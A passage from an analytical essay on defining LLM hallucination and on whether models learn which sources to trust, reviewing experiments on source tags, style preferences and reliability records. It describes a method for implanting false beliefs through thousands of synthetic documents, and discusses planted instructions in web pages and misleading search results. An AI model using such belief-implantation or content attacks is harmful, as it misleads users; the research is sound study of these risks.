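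The three types describe what the training data contained, which may not be what the model relied on. Suppose the data includes both the newspaper and the website. Answer B (1934, from the website) is both Type A and Type B. Answer C (1929) is Type A because the correct year was available, even though the model made its answer up. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether removing a document would have prevented an error. They traced only false claims, so their method would never examine a correct guess.

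### Verdicts on the five answers

The table applies these definitions and the philosophical standards to the five answers about the bridge. In this example, the bridge did open in 1931, the model read both the newspaper and the website in training, and it states every answer without hedging. Only Answer E includes a citation. For the definition by Liu and colleagues, the reference world consists of the page cited in Answer E and a set of official records that give 1931. "Fails" means that the answer is a hallucination under the definition or unjustified under the philosophical standard.

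| Standard | A: 1931, from the newspaper | B: 1934, from the website | C: 1929, made up | D: 1931, guessed | E: 1931, wrong citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with training data and input (Bang and colleagues) | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails on the citation |
| Not false in the reference world (Liu and colleagues) | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails on the citation |
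| Not a confident error (Kim and colleagues) | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes on the year |
| Correct and not misgrounded (Magesh and colleagues) | Passes, but incomplete | Fails | Fails | Passes, but incomplete | Fails |
| Agrees with established knowledge (Ravichander and colleagues) | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes if the cited page exists |
| Anti-reductionism | Passes if the model has a reason to prefer the newspaper | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
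| Reductionism | Passes if the model has grounds to trust the newspaper | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reliabilism | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails on the citation |

Answer E gets different verdicts because evaluators differ on whether a citation is itself a claim. Its citation implies "This page gives the year as 1931", which is false, so anyone who checks that claim will reject the answer. Kim and colleagues check only whether the answer matches the correct one. In their citation task, Ravichander and colleagues check whether a cited paper exists, but leave checking whether the paper supports the claim to later work.

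The conditions on Answer A reflect a disagreement about who needs reasons. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models as reliably transmitting information that people have already reasoned about, although the models have no access to the reasons. If that is right, a reliabilist would count Answer A as justified, but a reductionist would do so only if the developers' grounds for trusting the newspaper can substitute for the model's own.

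The reliabilist verdicts also depend on how narrowly one describes the process. *Chinese Chat Room* (Šekrst, 2024) suggests that language models with safeguards such as retrieval are generally reliable. It mentions a test in which GPT-4 Turbo was factually consistent 97.5% of the time, but warns that this is only a sample metric. Ravichander and colleagues found that the same model got 4% of software packages wrong, but 86% of the claims in its answers to certain yes-or-no questions. The subject also matters because models fabricate more about things that are rare in their training data. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones, so a developer could ask about imaginary bridges to estimate how often a model makes things up about obscure real ones.

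### The inherited error

Only the definition by Bang and colleagues excludes answer B (1934, from the website) from hallucination. Others explicitly include such errors. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), for example, lists "imitative falsehoods", misconceptions that a model repeats from its training data, among the sources of hallucination.

Most of the definitions reject Answer B because 1934 is wrong, whereas the philosophers reject it because the model had poor grounds for it. If the model had read only the website, an anti-reductionist would accept the answer even though it is false. If the newspaper had been wrong this time and the website right, none of the definitions would count "1934" as a hallucination, but reductionists and reliabilists would still reject it because of the website's poor record.

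Šekrst's *Unjustified untrue "beliefs"* treats training data as the justification for a model's predictions, so a hallucination is a prediction the data does not justify. This is close to Bang and colleagues' definition, except that Šekrst denies that all data carries the same weight. Training text includes both social media and scientific papers, and having many supporting pages does not make a claim true.

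Šekrst uses justification logic, in which t:F means that t is a justification for the statement F. Some versions include the rule

t:F → F,

which says that anything with a justification is true. The rule is sensible if t is a mathematical proof. If t could be any web page, every rumour on social media would be true. Without the rule, a claim can have a justification and still be false, which leaves room for the inherited error. But the logic doesn't say how good a justification a website provides. Somebody still has to decide that, as with the conflict policy.

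### The lucky guess

Answer D (1931, guessed) is not a hallucination under any of the five definitions, but it fails all three philosophical standards. It passes under the definition by Bang and colleagues only because the training data include the newspaper's article. If a developer removed the article and the model made the same guess, the guess would count as a hallucination, even though the model had never used the article. An answer therefore has support in the training data if the data contain a matching claim, even if the model didn't rely on it.

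A correct answer can still be objectionable, because the user will also rely on the next one. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* compares a calibrated laboratory test that reports "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" with a model that produces the same sentence because such numbers are common in lab reports. Even if both are right this time, only the laboratory has ways to discover a later error.

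Asking a question several times can expose a guess, because a model that is guessing will often change its answer. Kim and colleagues recommend rewording a question about ten times to distinguish two kinds of confident error. If the model answers correctly under some rewording, instruction or sampling setting, they infer that it has access to the knowledge and call the error a "semantic illusion". If it never answers correctly and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a "confabulation".

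This test can count a lucky guess as knowledge. If a model guesses independently each time among ten equally likely years, the chance that at least one of ten guesses is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 30 guesses, it is about 96%. A real model's guesses are less independent, which lowers the risk, but requiring several correct answers instead of one would lower it further. The test would not apply to answer D, because Kim and colleagues apply the labels only when the first answer is wrong.

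A more direct approach is to control what the model could have known. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises the usual reliance on correct outputs and instead judges whether a response was appropriate given the information available. Some of its questions are about recent events that the model may have missed, and others are about a figure missing from a supplied document. Stating the missing figure confidently would be inappropriate even if it happened to be right.

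### Whether falsity alone should count

The best argument for counting only false claims is that a false claim does the same harm wherever it came from. If a user puts the wrong year on a plaque, it makes no difference whether the model read that year somewhere or made it up. An evaluator can also check whether an answer is false without seeing the training data or knowing what happened inside the model. The evaluator will pass lucky guesses, but a model that guesses among ten years will be wrong about 90% of the time, so over many questions the guessing will show in its score.

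A score based on false claims can miss unsupported ones when guessing is easy. Suppose 95% of the bridges in a test are open, and a model answers yes whenever it is asked whether a bridge is open. It makes few errors, but it is wrong about every closed bridge, and would have answered yes even if it had been given a page reporting the closure. The score would reveal this only if the evaluator included enough closed bridges.

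An error rate also doesn't show what to fix. Suppose one model takes every date from the newspaper, and another has accurate records for nine bridges in ten and invents dates for the rest. Both are wrong about 10% of the time, but Bang and colleagues would give the first a hallucination rate of zero and the second a rate of about 10%. The first model needs better sources, because abstaining on every date from the newspaper would withhold nine correct dates for each wrong one. The second needs to learn to abstain when it has no record.

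Counting false claims also depends on testimony, because the evaluator's reference is usually something people wrote. If the reference were the website, Answer B would be correct and Answer A would be a hallucination. Ravichander and colleagues accept that other evaluators could reach different verdicts by choosing different sources.

A justification standard would catch the lucky guess and penalise the website's date even when it was right. But it would miss some harm, because the model that repeats the newspaper might never make an unjustified claim and still get one date in ten wrong. It would also miss one kind of luck. Suppose the newspaper's reporter mistakenly wrote 1913 and a printing error turned it into 1931. The model's answer would come from a good source but be true only by accident. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used similar ones in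 1963 to argue that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

A standard that considers only how text is produced can also be too broad to be useful. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that chatbots produce text without any check on whether it is true. If the lack of a check made an answer defective, all five answers about the bridge would fail. A developer needs a standard that distinguishes between a date the model learned from a good newspaper and one it made up.

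Judging whether an answer is justified requires knowing where it came from, which is hard to find out. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, and even a match does not prove that the model used it. Truth is easier to check, so evaluators should score it for every answer and investigate support for a sample, recording the two separately as Magesh and colleagues do. The sample should include correct answers. If a model gave 100 correct opening years and only 60 of them appeared anywhere in its training data or input, the other 40 would need further checking. Some might be sound inferences from other facts, but the rest would be guesses counted as knowledge because they were correct.

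## Whether models can learn in training which sources to trust

A reductionist would accept Answer A (1931, from the newspaper) only if the model had grounds for trusting the newspaper. A model that answers from memory can't check the source, so those grounds must have had their effect when it was trained on the two dates, by making it absorb the newspaper's date more strongly than the website's. Pretraining doesn't require this, because it rewards the model as much for predicting a false sentence as for predicting a true one. But a model might learn to do it anyway. Other documents tend to repeat what an encyclopedia reports and often don't repeat what an anonymous forum post says, so absorbing more from encyclopedias could help a model predict other text.

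### A reliable tag and an unreliable one

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) tested whether a model learned to tell two artificial sources apart. The model, Pythia, has 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers took 4,000 famous people from a database and replaced their names with random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training texts were definitions that linked an alias to a name. Others were questions and answers that used only the alias, such as a question about what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Each definition began with a tag, a random string of six characters, that represented the source.

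The first stage of training included definitions of 1,000 people under each of two tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the questions and answers about the same alias, while those with the unreliable tag never did. An unreliable definition might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers described somebody who had lived in the UK. Since both tags were random strings, the model could learn the difference only from this pattern.

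The second stage contained only new definitions, for 320 more people under each tag. This time the definitions under both tags were correct. The training data had no questions about these people, so nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases. A model that had learned the link between "qwe" and Marie Curie, for example, should answer that qwe was a scientist. The model got more of these questions right when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions with fresh tags and aliases, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it was making more use of what it had read under the reliable tag rather than simply memorising it better.

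Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because nobody designed the training to produce it. The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in three other language models and, in a similar experiment, in a program that classified images of digits.

Some of the variations are less reassuring. In one, only 95% of the tags correctly indicated whether a definition was true. The model then absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers in its training data showed which definitions were true. Truth-discovery algorithms had the same weakness in the simulations of planted falsehoods.

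The researchers also included a third tag that first appeared in the second stage. For a reductionist, this tag is like an unknown author, and the model should learn less from it than from the reliable tag. But when asked directly for names, the model did better with the unknown tag than with either of the others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and the reliable tag came out ahead when they trained the model on both stages at once. In the original version, though, the model's behavior looks more like what an anti-reductionist would recommend, which is to accept unknown sources by default and discount a source known to be bad.

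### Why a tag might change what a model absorbs

The researchers' main explanation concerns the way training adjusts a model's parameters. Every training text has a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters so that the model predicts that text better. If the gradients of two texts point the same way, learning one of them also helps with the other. The researchers measured this with the cosine similarity,

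alignment = (g₁ · g₂) ÷ (|g₁| × |g₂|),

where g₁ is the gradient of a definition and g₂ is the gradient of a question and answer about the same person. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

During the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag improves the model's answers to questions about that person, while learning one with the unreliable tag makes them worse. Training on small batches of text tends to favour parameters at which the gradients of different batches agree, so it could make the gradients from definitions and questions agree more for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. Learning a new definition with the reliable tag would then also change the model's answers to questions, whereas a new definition with the unreliable tag would mostly teach the model to reproduce the definition.

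The measurements fit this account. Before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the gradients of those with the reliable tag were already better aligned with those of the matching questions. The effect also weakened as batch size increased, and practically vanished when each update used all the data. But the model did worse on everything with large batches, which makes the batch-size result hard to interpret.

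The model probably applied any discount for unreliability when it learned each definition, rather than storing all the definitions and using only the reliable ones when it answered. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect, from the model's internal activity during a question, which tag had introduced the alias. In the standard version of the experiment, the classifier failed, so the model probably did not use the tag while answering.

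A person who learns that a newspaper has been inventing stories can go back and doubt what she read in it. A model that discounts sources only while training on them could not do the same, because it would have kept the claims without a usable record of where they came from.

### Two invented news outlets

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran a test with sources that looked more like real ones. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no outlet attached, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers defined an outlet's reliability as the share of these unattributed descriptions that matched it. For the other 20, the model had only the conflicting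 reports, and the researchers asked it what those chatbots did.

| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Share of answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

The model clearly learned which outlet to follow, even when the better one was wrong a quarter of the time. It is harder to tell whether it also learned how far to trust that outlet. If TechNews is right 75% of the time, siding with it every time gives the most correct answers, so the model's 92% is close to the best strategy. Hume's wise man would also be less confident than if TechNews were always right. Testing for that lower confidence would require comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two descriptions, because it would choose the same description either way.

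The test also measured only recall, and a model that can repeat the more reliable outlet's report may still fail to use it. Berglund and colleagues tried a harder version in which the model had to behave like the chatbot that outlet described, but the early results were inconclusive.

### Agreement with the majority

Both experiments taught models about artificial sources. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, instead looked for preferences that a model already had from pretraining. They wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people in different styles, so that a newspaper-style text might give one birth year for a person and a novel-style text another. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on these biographies, then checked which version of each fact it assigned a higher probability.

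The model favoured the newspaper style over the novel style for 64% of facts and over the social media style for 61%, where 50% would mean no preference. It had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It also favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text for 60% of facts. The preference for newspapers over novels was much stronger for birth dates (80%) than for employers (55%). This preference persisted when the researchers tested the model with statements written like a novel, so the model was not just matching the style of the question.

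The models learned these preferences in ordinary pretraining, without tags or deliberate teaching, and in tests on several sizes of Pythia, the larger models had stronger preferences. The preferences are somewhat sensible, since newspapers are more dependable about birth dates than novels are. But style is easy to copy, and the website that dates the bridge to 1934 would presumably get the same advantage if it were written like a careful newspaper.

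Li and colleagues suspected that models favour features of text that tend to accompany agreement with other texts. To test this, they gave conflicting biographies of the same people to two invented newspapers, opening each biography with a phrase such as "According to" and the newspaper's name. For some people, they added plain biographies that supported one newspaper or the other. When the plain biographies were evenly split, the model had almost no preference between the newspapers. When most supported one newspaper, the model came to favour it even on people for whom the training data contained only the two conflicting reports.

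In all three experiments, then, the models learned to treat a source as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text, and no claim was checked against anything else. Such evidence meets Fricker's standard but not that of the stricter form of reductionism.

It is also risky where sources copy one another. If five other sites repeated the website's mistakes, the newspaper would seem unreliable, and the model might discount the newspaper's reports even about bridges the other sites never mention. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which can seem well supported because so many documents repeat them.

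### False documents that carry a warning

A developer who knows that some documents are false could label them instead of leaving the model to work it out. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested such labels while studying how to implant false beliefs in models. To implant a claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, that treated it as true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on the mixture. One false claim was that cakes should be baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

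To find out whether the model believed the claim or merely repeated it, the researchers looked for three kinds of evidence. First, they checked whether the model used the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Second, they checked whether the model stood by the claim when challenged. They told it that its recent training had included something false and asked what it really believed, or had a second model argue with it over four turns. In both kinds of test, a separate model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

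Finally, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity for 200 true and false statements about other subjects, then checked whether the classifier labelled the implanted claim as true. A test like this would suit philosophers who think testimony depends on what the speaker believes. But the researchers point out that a classifier may also respond to features of the text unrelated to truth.

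Claims implanted through unlabelled documents usually passed all three tests. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were implanted more weakly. Slocum and colleagues call these claims egregious.

They then put a warning at the top of every document, saying it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. These warnings weakened models' belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, such as a claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Attributing the documents to a country called "Makebelievistan" didn't help with the plausible claims either. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether a document was trustworthy, models easily spotted the warning and recognised that the contents were false.

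In the terms of the testimony debate, each warning was a defeater. The model could recognise it as one but still absorbed the plausible claims. The warnings helped mainly where the model already had good reason to reject the claim. A false opening year for a bridge is highly plausible, because nothing about the bridge makes 1934 less believable than 1931.

The apparent authority of the sources did not matter much either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or nobody, and the model believed the claims to the same degree in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it changed other things about the documents besides their apparent authority.

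One kind of label did work when the researchers trained the model on conversations. Each conversation opened with an instruction to pretend that a list of claims, labelled as false, were true. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the model did not believe the claims. They suggest that it learned the claims as part of a role and kept them out of its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents reduced belief but did not fully prevent it.

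### Why the tags worked and the warnings mostly failed

These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones, but the models had very different training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on 1,000 definitions under each tag, along with questions that it could answer better by absorbing one kind of definition and not the other. Slocum and colleagues added their warnings without any such practice. Their model had to predict 450°F in a document about cakes after the warning, but nothing in the training data required it to keep answering 350°F when the warning was absent. Slocum and colleagues also used far more repetition, with about 20 million tokens about a single claim, compared with a one-line definition in the other study.

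Practice with many different claims seems to matter. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger trained a model with eight billion parameters on documents about thousands of false claims, each stated in a special tag before the document. They then put a new false claim in the tag and asked simple questions about it. The model treated the claim as its own knowledge in 9% of its answers before training, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000. They also included some documents with true claims in the tag, to keep the model from learning that whatever followed the tag was false.

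These tests put the new claim in the model's input, so they do not show that a tag changes what a model absorbs in training. But they do show that a model can learn to treat all text with a certain tag the same way. A developer who wanted warnings to work might therefore need to train the model on thousands of examples in which relying on a document with a warning led to wrong answers. Until someone shows that this works with real documents, it would be safer to leave a document known to be false out of the training data than to include it with a warning.

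### Web addresses and quality scores in pretraining

The experiments described so far adjusted models that had already been pretrained. Developers can also attach source information from the start of pretraining, as Gao and colleagues did when they put each page's domain name before its text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports that full web addresses reduce the training data needed by even more. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched the average test scores of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The benefit appeared when the test questions came with five worked examples, but almost disappeared without them.

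*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that quality scores had given no such benefit because they were too coarse, with only three levels. The earlier result had seemed odd, because a quality rating seems closer than a web address to what a model would need to decide whom to trust. When the researchers used the same ratings with one more digit, the model again matched the 100-billion-token baseline after 60 billion tokens. The models' average scores on nine tests after 100 billion tokens were as follows.

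| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Domain name only | 47.2% |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6% |
| Fine quality score | 47.3% |
| Detailed topic and format | 47.3% |
| Five new tokens with no set meaning | 47.1% |

Scores rise slowly by this stage, so a 40% saving in training text corresponds to a gain of about one percentage point. That gain is useful to a developer who pays for the computing, but the model could achieve it without trusting good sources more than bad ones.

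The quality scores came from a program trained to predict another model's rating of how educational a page is. Like the classifier used for Olmo 3, the program did not measure reliability.

Gao and colleagues found more evidence that the labels can help without conveying anything about trust. They replaced each domain name with a random string, so that every page from Wikipedia carried the same meaningless code, and the model did just as well. The benefit therefore did not depend on the reputation of names like "wikipedia.org", but a model could still have learned which codes marked reliable pages, as Pythia did with its random tags. Stronger evidence comes from short topic labels, such as "technology leader biography", which worked almost as well as addresses although a topic reveals little about whether a page is accurate. The five tokens in the table above also helped, although they carried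 no information about the page at all.

Labels may simply help a model organise its training text. A student who reads a thousand loose pages will learn faster if somebody sorts them by publisher, even if she never finds out which publishers check their facts. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learns to prioritise useful sources or forms a better-structured picture of the text without learning which parts are good. Fan and colleagues also conclude that nobody clearly understands why the labels help.

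Part of the apparent speed-up comes from simple copying. An address such as "en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata" contains the page's topic, so the model can predict some of the page's words by copying them from the address. Fan and colleagues think this explains why prediction improved so quickly with full addresses, though copying alone would not raise the test scores.

The tests are also poor at detecting trust because they mostly cover general knowledge and common sense, on which reputable sources seldom disagree. Gao and colleagues' most relevant test is TruthfulQA, made up of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The model trained with domain names scored 38.5%, and the ordinary model scored 35.2%. However, they trained each model only once, and training the ordinary model on 50% more text raised its score almost as much, to 37.8%.

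Their model had learned that sites differ. When they put a web address before each of a set of common-sense questions, it got 60.9% right after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. Without an address, it got 54.7%. A model that could imitate both sites without having learned which to trust would show the same pattern, because it would answer better when imitating the better site. Someone who asks when the bridge opened doesn't supply an address, so the answer she gets depends on which site the model draws on by default.

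### An experiment that would decide the matter

To find out whether pretraining can teach a model whom to trust, one would have to separate a source's accuracy from its style, its fame and its agreement with the majority. A developer could do this with invented bridges:

1. Create a newspaper that gives the right opening year for 90% of bridges and a website that gives it for 60%, and write the pages of both in the same mixture of styles.
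2. For several thousand bridges, add an official record with the correct year. For many of these, also add copies of the website's mistakes on other sites, so that the wrong year appears more often than the right one.
3. For another 400 bridges, include one page from the newspaper and one from the website that disagree about the year, and nothing else.
4. Mix all these pages into ordinary web text, each with its address, and pretrain a model from the beginning.
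5. After the usual post-training, ask when each of the 400 bridges opened, without mentioning either source.

A model that weighted the sources correctly would assign the newspaper's year six times the probability of the website's, the same ratio Bayes' rule gave for the original bridge. A model that had only learned to sort pages by site would have no overall preference, so it would favour the newspaper for about 200 of the 400 bridges, and rarely for more than 220. If the model weighted sources by how often other pages agreed with them, the copied mistakes would lead it to favour the website.

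The developer would also need to train a second model with the two sources' accuracies swapped, to check that the preference depended on each source's record of accuracy and not on its name. A third model, trained without addresses, would show whether the preference depended on them. To test whether the model had also learned how far to trust each source, the developer should include other bridges that appear in only one source. For these, the model should give the newspaper's year with about 90% confidence and the website's with about 60%.

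Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would be worthwhile, because the tags had a greater effect in larger models. If large models came close to the six-to-one ratio, developers could keep sources of mixed quality in the training data, as long as they also kept the addresses. If even large models split evenly or followed the copies, developers would have to judge the sources themselves before training.

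## Whether models judge sources well when they read them

A model that reads a page while answering is better placed to judge the source than a model in training, because it can consider the page's author, web address and date before it replies. On both main views of testimony, a reader must do this well, either to notice signs that a report is unreliable or to find positive reasons to trust it. Researchers can test both abilities by giving a model documents and changing one thing at a time, such as who wrote them or how often the source has been right.

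### Orders and claims

Developers' published rules address one danger in such documents, planted instructions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* both say that models should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not orders. If a web page includes an instruction to ignore the user, the model should treat that as a fact about the page.

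A model that ignores instructions in a web page still has to decide whether to believe the rest of the page. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, imagines two messages from a website that sells airline tickets. One tells the reader to ignore the seller's competitors even if they are cheaper, and the other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The first contains an order, which a model can decline to follow. The second is testimony, and a model can't tell from its wording whether the seller is lying.

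Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented cases in which a search had returned a misleading document. The model had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for the user. Without a fact-check of the claim or a warning about the source, the models passed on between 62% and 98% of the documents. GPT-4.1 passed on 90%, but only 45% when given the fact-check, 25% when given the warning, and 7% when given both. The warning reduced the rate more than the fact-check did in all 19 models.

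These models treated the warning as a defeater, unlike the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents with warnings at the top. A warning therefore seems to help much more when a model reads it just before answering than when the model reads it in training. But someone had to write the warning, and the figures cover only misleading documents, so they don't show whether a warning would also make a model reject an accurate one.

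### Institutions, individuals and repeated claims

Without a warning, a model has to judge a source from whatever other information it has about that source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this. The researchers wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organisations. The tables in each pair disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each value when neither table had a source, then named a source above each table and measured how much the probabilities changed. They invented the sources too, so that no model could draw on training text about a real newspaper.

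The models preferred a table with any source to one with no source. Most ranked governments first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 preferred both governments and newspapers to either kind of individual. Lackey's modest reasons for trust include the kind of speaker, and the models seem to have learned something similar from text. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Popularity is a poorer guide to reliability than the kind of source, as the gossip sites in Google's research showed.

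When neither table had a source, the model had two conflicting reports and no reason to prefer either, so reductionists and anti-reductionists would both want it to abstain. The researchers repeated the test with "Can't be answered" as a third option. Twelve of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 50%, and seven gave it less than 5%.

The preference for institutions was also easy to overturn. The researchers set one table from a government against a table from a social media user, then showed the user's table twice. All the models switched to the user's version, and the repetition moved the probabilities by 30 percentage points on average. Two different users with separate copies of the table moved them by 34 points. But when the researchers named both users above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government. The models were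 responding much more to the repeated text than to the second user. A copy isn't an independent report even when it comes from someone else, and in the first test it came from the same user.

Telling models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained one model, Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, to answer as if it had seen each table only once. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to minimise

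0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition),

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term preserves the student's original preferences, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, and the tests used governments and social media users. The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repeating an unattributed table from 46 points to about 10. The preference for the government over no source fell from 30 points to 22.

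This repair makes a model consistent but not necessarily correct, because a student whose teacher relies on the wrong source will keep relying on it. After training, the model also treated two users with separate tables more like two users named above one table. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the second user looked the fact up or copied it, which the tables didn't show.

### Knowing a source's record and using it

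*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) supplies the information those tables lacked, using 500 scenarios that state how often each source has been right and which observation each report came from. In one test, two observers disagree about a fact such as an item's location. The first observer was right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the second in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which observer had the better record and, in a separate conversation, whose report it supported. They then swapped the records and asked again.

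When a question has two possible answers, a source that is right seven times in eight favours its answer by 7 to 1, while one that is right half the time provides no evidence for either answer. If the two disagree, a reader with nothing else to go on should always side with the better source, so swapping their track records should change how often she sides with a given source by 100 percentage points.

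| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All six models could identify the more reliable observer, but only some used that information in their choices. GPT-6 Sol chose as a reductionist would, while the observers' records had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choices. The records had little effect on GPT-5.4's choices, which depended heavily on whether two reports came from separate observations.

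Models also handled repetition better in the scenarios. Repeating a report changed the choices of Qwen3.5-27B by only 2 points, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation changed them by 6. A second speaker with a separate observation changed them by 59. The model could therefore discount copies when the text identified where each report came from, but web pages that copy each other seldom include this information.

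Instructions in the prompt can sometimes get a model to use a record it would otherwise ignore. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect of swapping the records on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 point to 26. It reached 64 points when they also added a general rule about how to weigh evidence. The same additions did not increase the effect in a smaller, nine-billion-parameter model.

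Small models have trouble even when a source's record is a single number. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave models of two to three billion parameters multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was right. The hint multiplied the odds of that answer by a roughly constant factor, regardless of how likely the model had considered it before. Evidence has the same effect in Bayes' rule, but the factor was the wrong size, with the dog's hint raising the odds about as much as the friend's.

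In a further test, the researchers told two of the models how often the source of the hint was right. If it is right with probability r on questions with four options, and its mistakes are spread evenly, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by

3r ÷ (1 − r).

At 25% accuracy, this equals 1 and the hint should change nothing. At 0%, the hint rules the answer out. In both cases, both models instead became considerably more likely to give the suggested answer. They became less likely to give an answer when the hint said it was wrong, so they could follow a negative statement but did not apply what they had been told about reliability.

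Web pages don't come with accuracy ratings, so a model usually has to estimate how accurate a page is. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at giving more weight to reliable sources. A source's popularity affected the models more than its reliability did. When models were asked to rate each source first, the correlation between the researchers' measure of reliability and how much a model's judgment shifted was 0.09. The correlation rose to 0.46 when the models' own ratings replaced that measure, so much of the problem was that the models misjudged the sources.

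### Statistics that cannot be right

A careful reader also checks whether a report makes sense. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models do this, using statistics that could not have come from the method the source describes. In one example, an analyst studies 2,400 customers and reports that 75% of them stayed, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. An interval from a sample of that size should be about 3.5 percentage points wide, but this one is 0.06 points wide. When the researchers showed six models this claim on its own and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. They did less well on two examples that required specialist knowledge.

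The researchers then put such claims into workplace message threads, where four sources gave conflicting estimates and the model had to choose one figure. They scored the analyst's influence from 0, if the model's figure matched the average of the other sources, to 1, if it matched the analyst's. When nobody agreed with the analyst, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 and 0.48. Across all six models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

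Some models noticed the problem but still relied on the flawed source. In one thread, the analyst put customer retention at 49%, with an impossibly narrow interval, while the other sources put it at about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval "seems unrealistically precise", then decided to give the analyst's work significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a defeater in that thread, whatever it takes for a model to "have" one. Other cases are less clear. The researchers could usually tell from two models' internal activity whether a statistic was valid when it appeared alone, but they did little better than chance when it appeared in a thread. These models could recognise the problem but seem not to have looked for it. A hearer who would spot a lie if asked to check, but never checks, doesn't meet Goldberg and Henderson's monitoring requirement.

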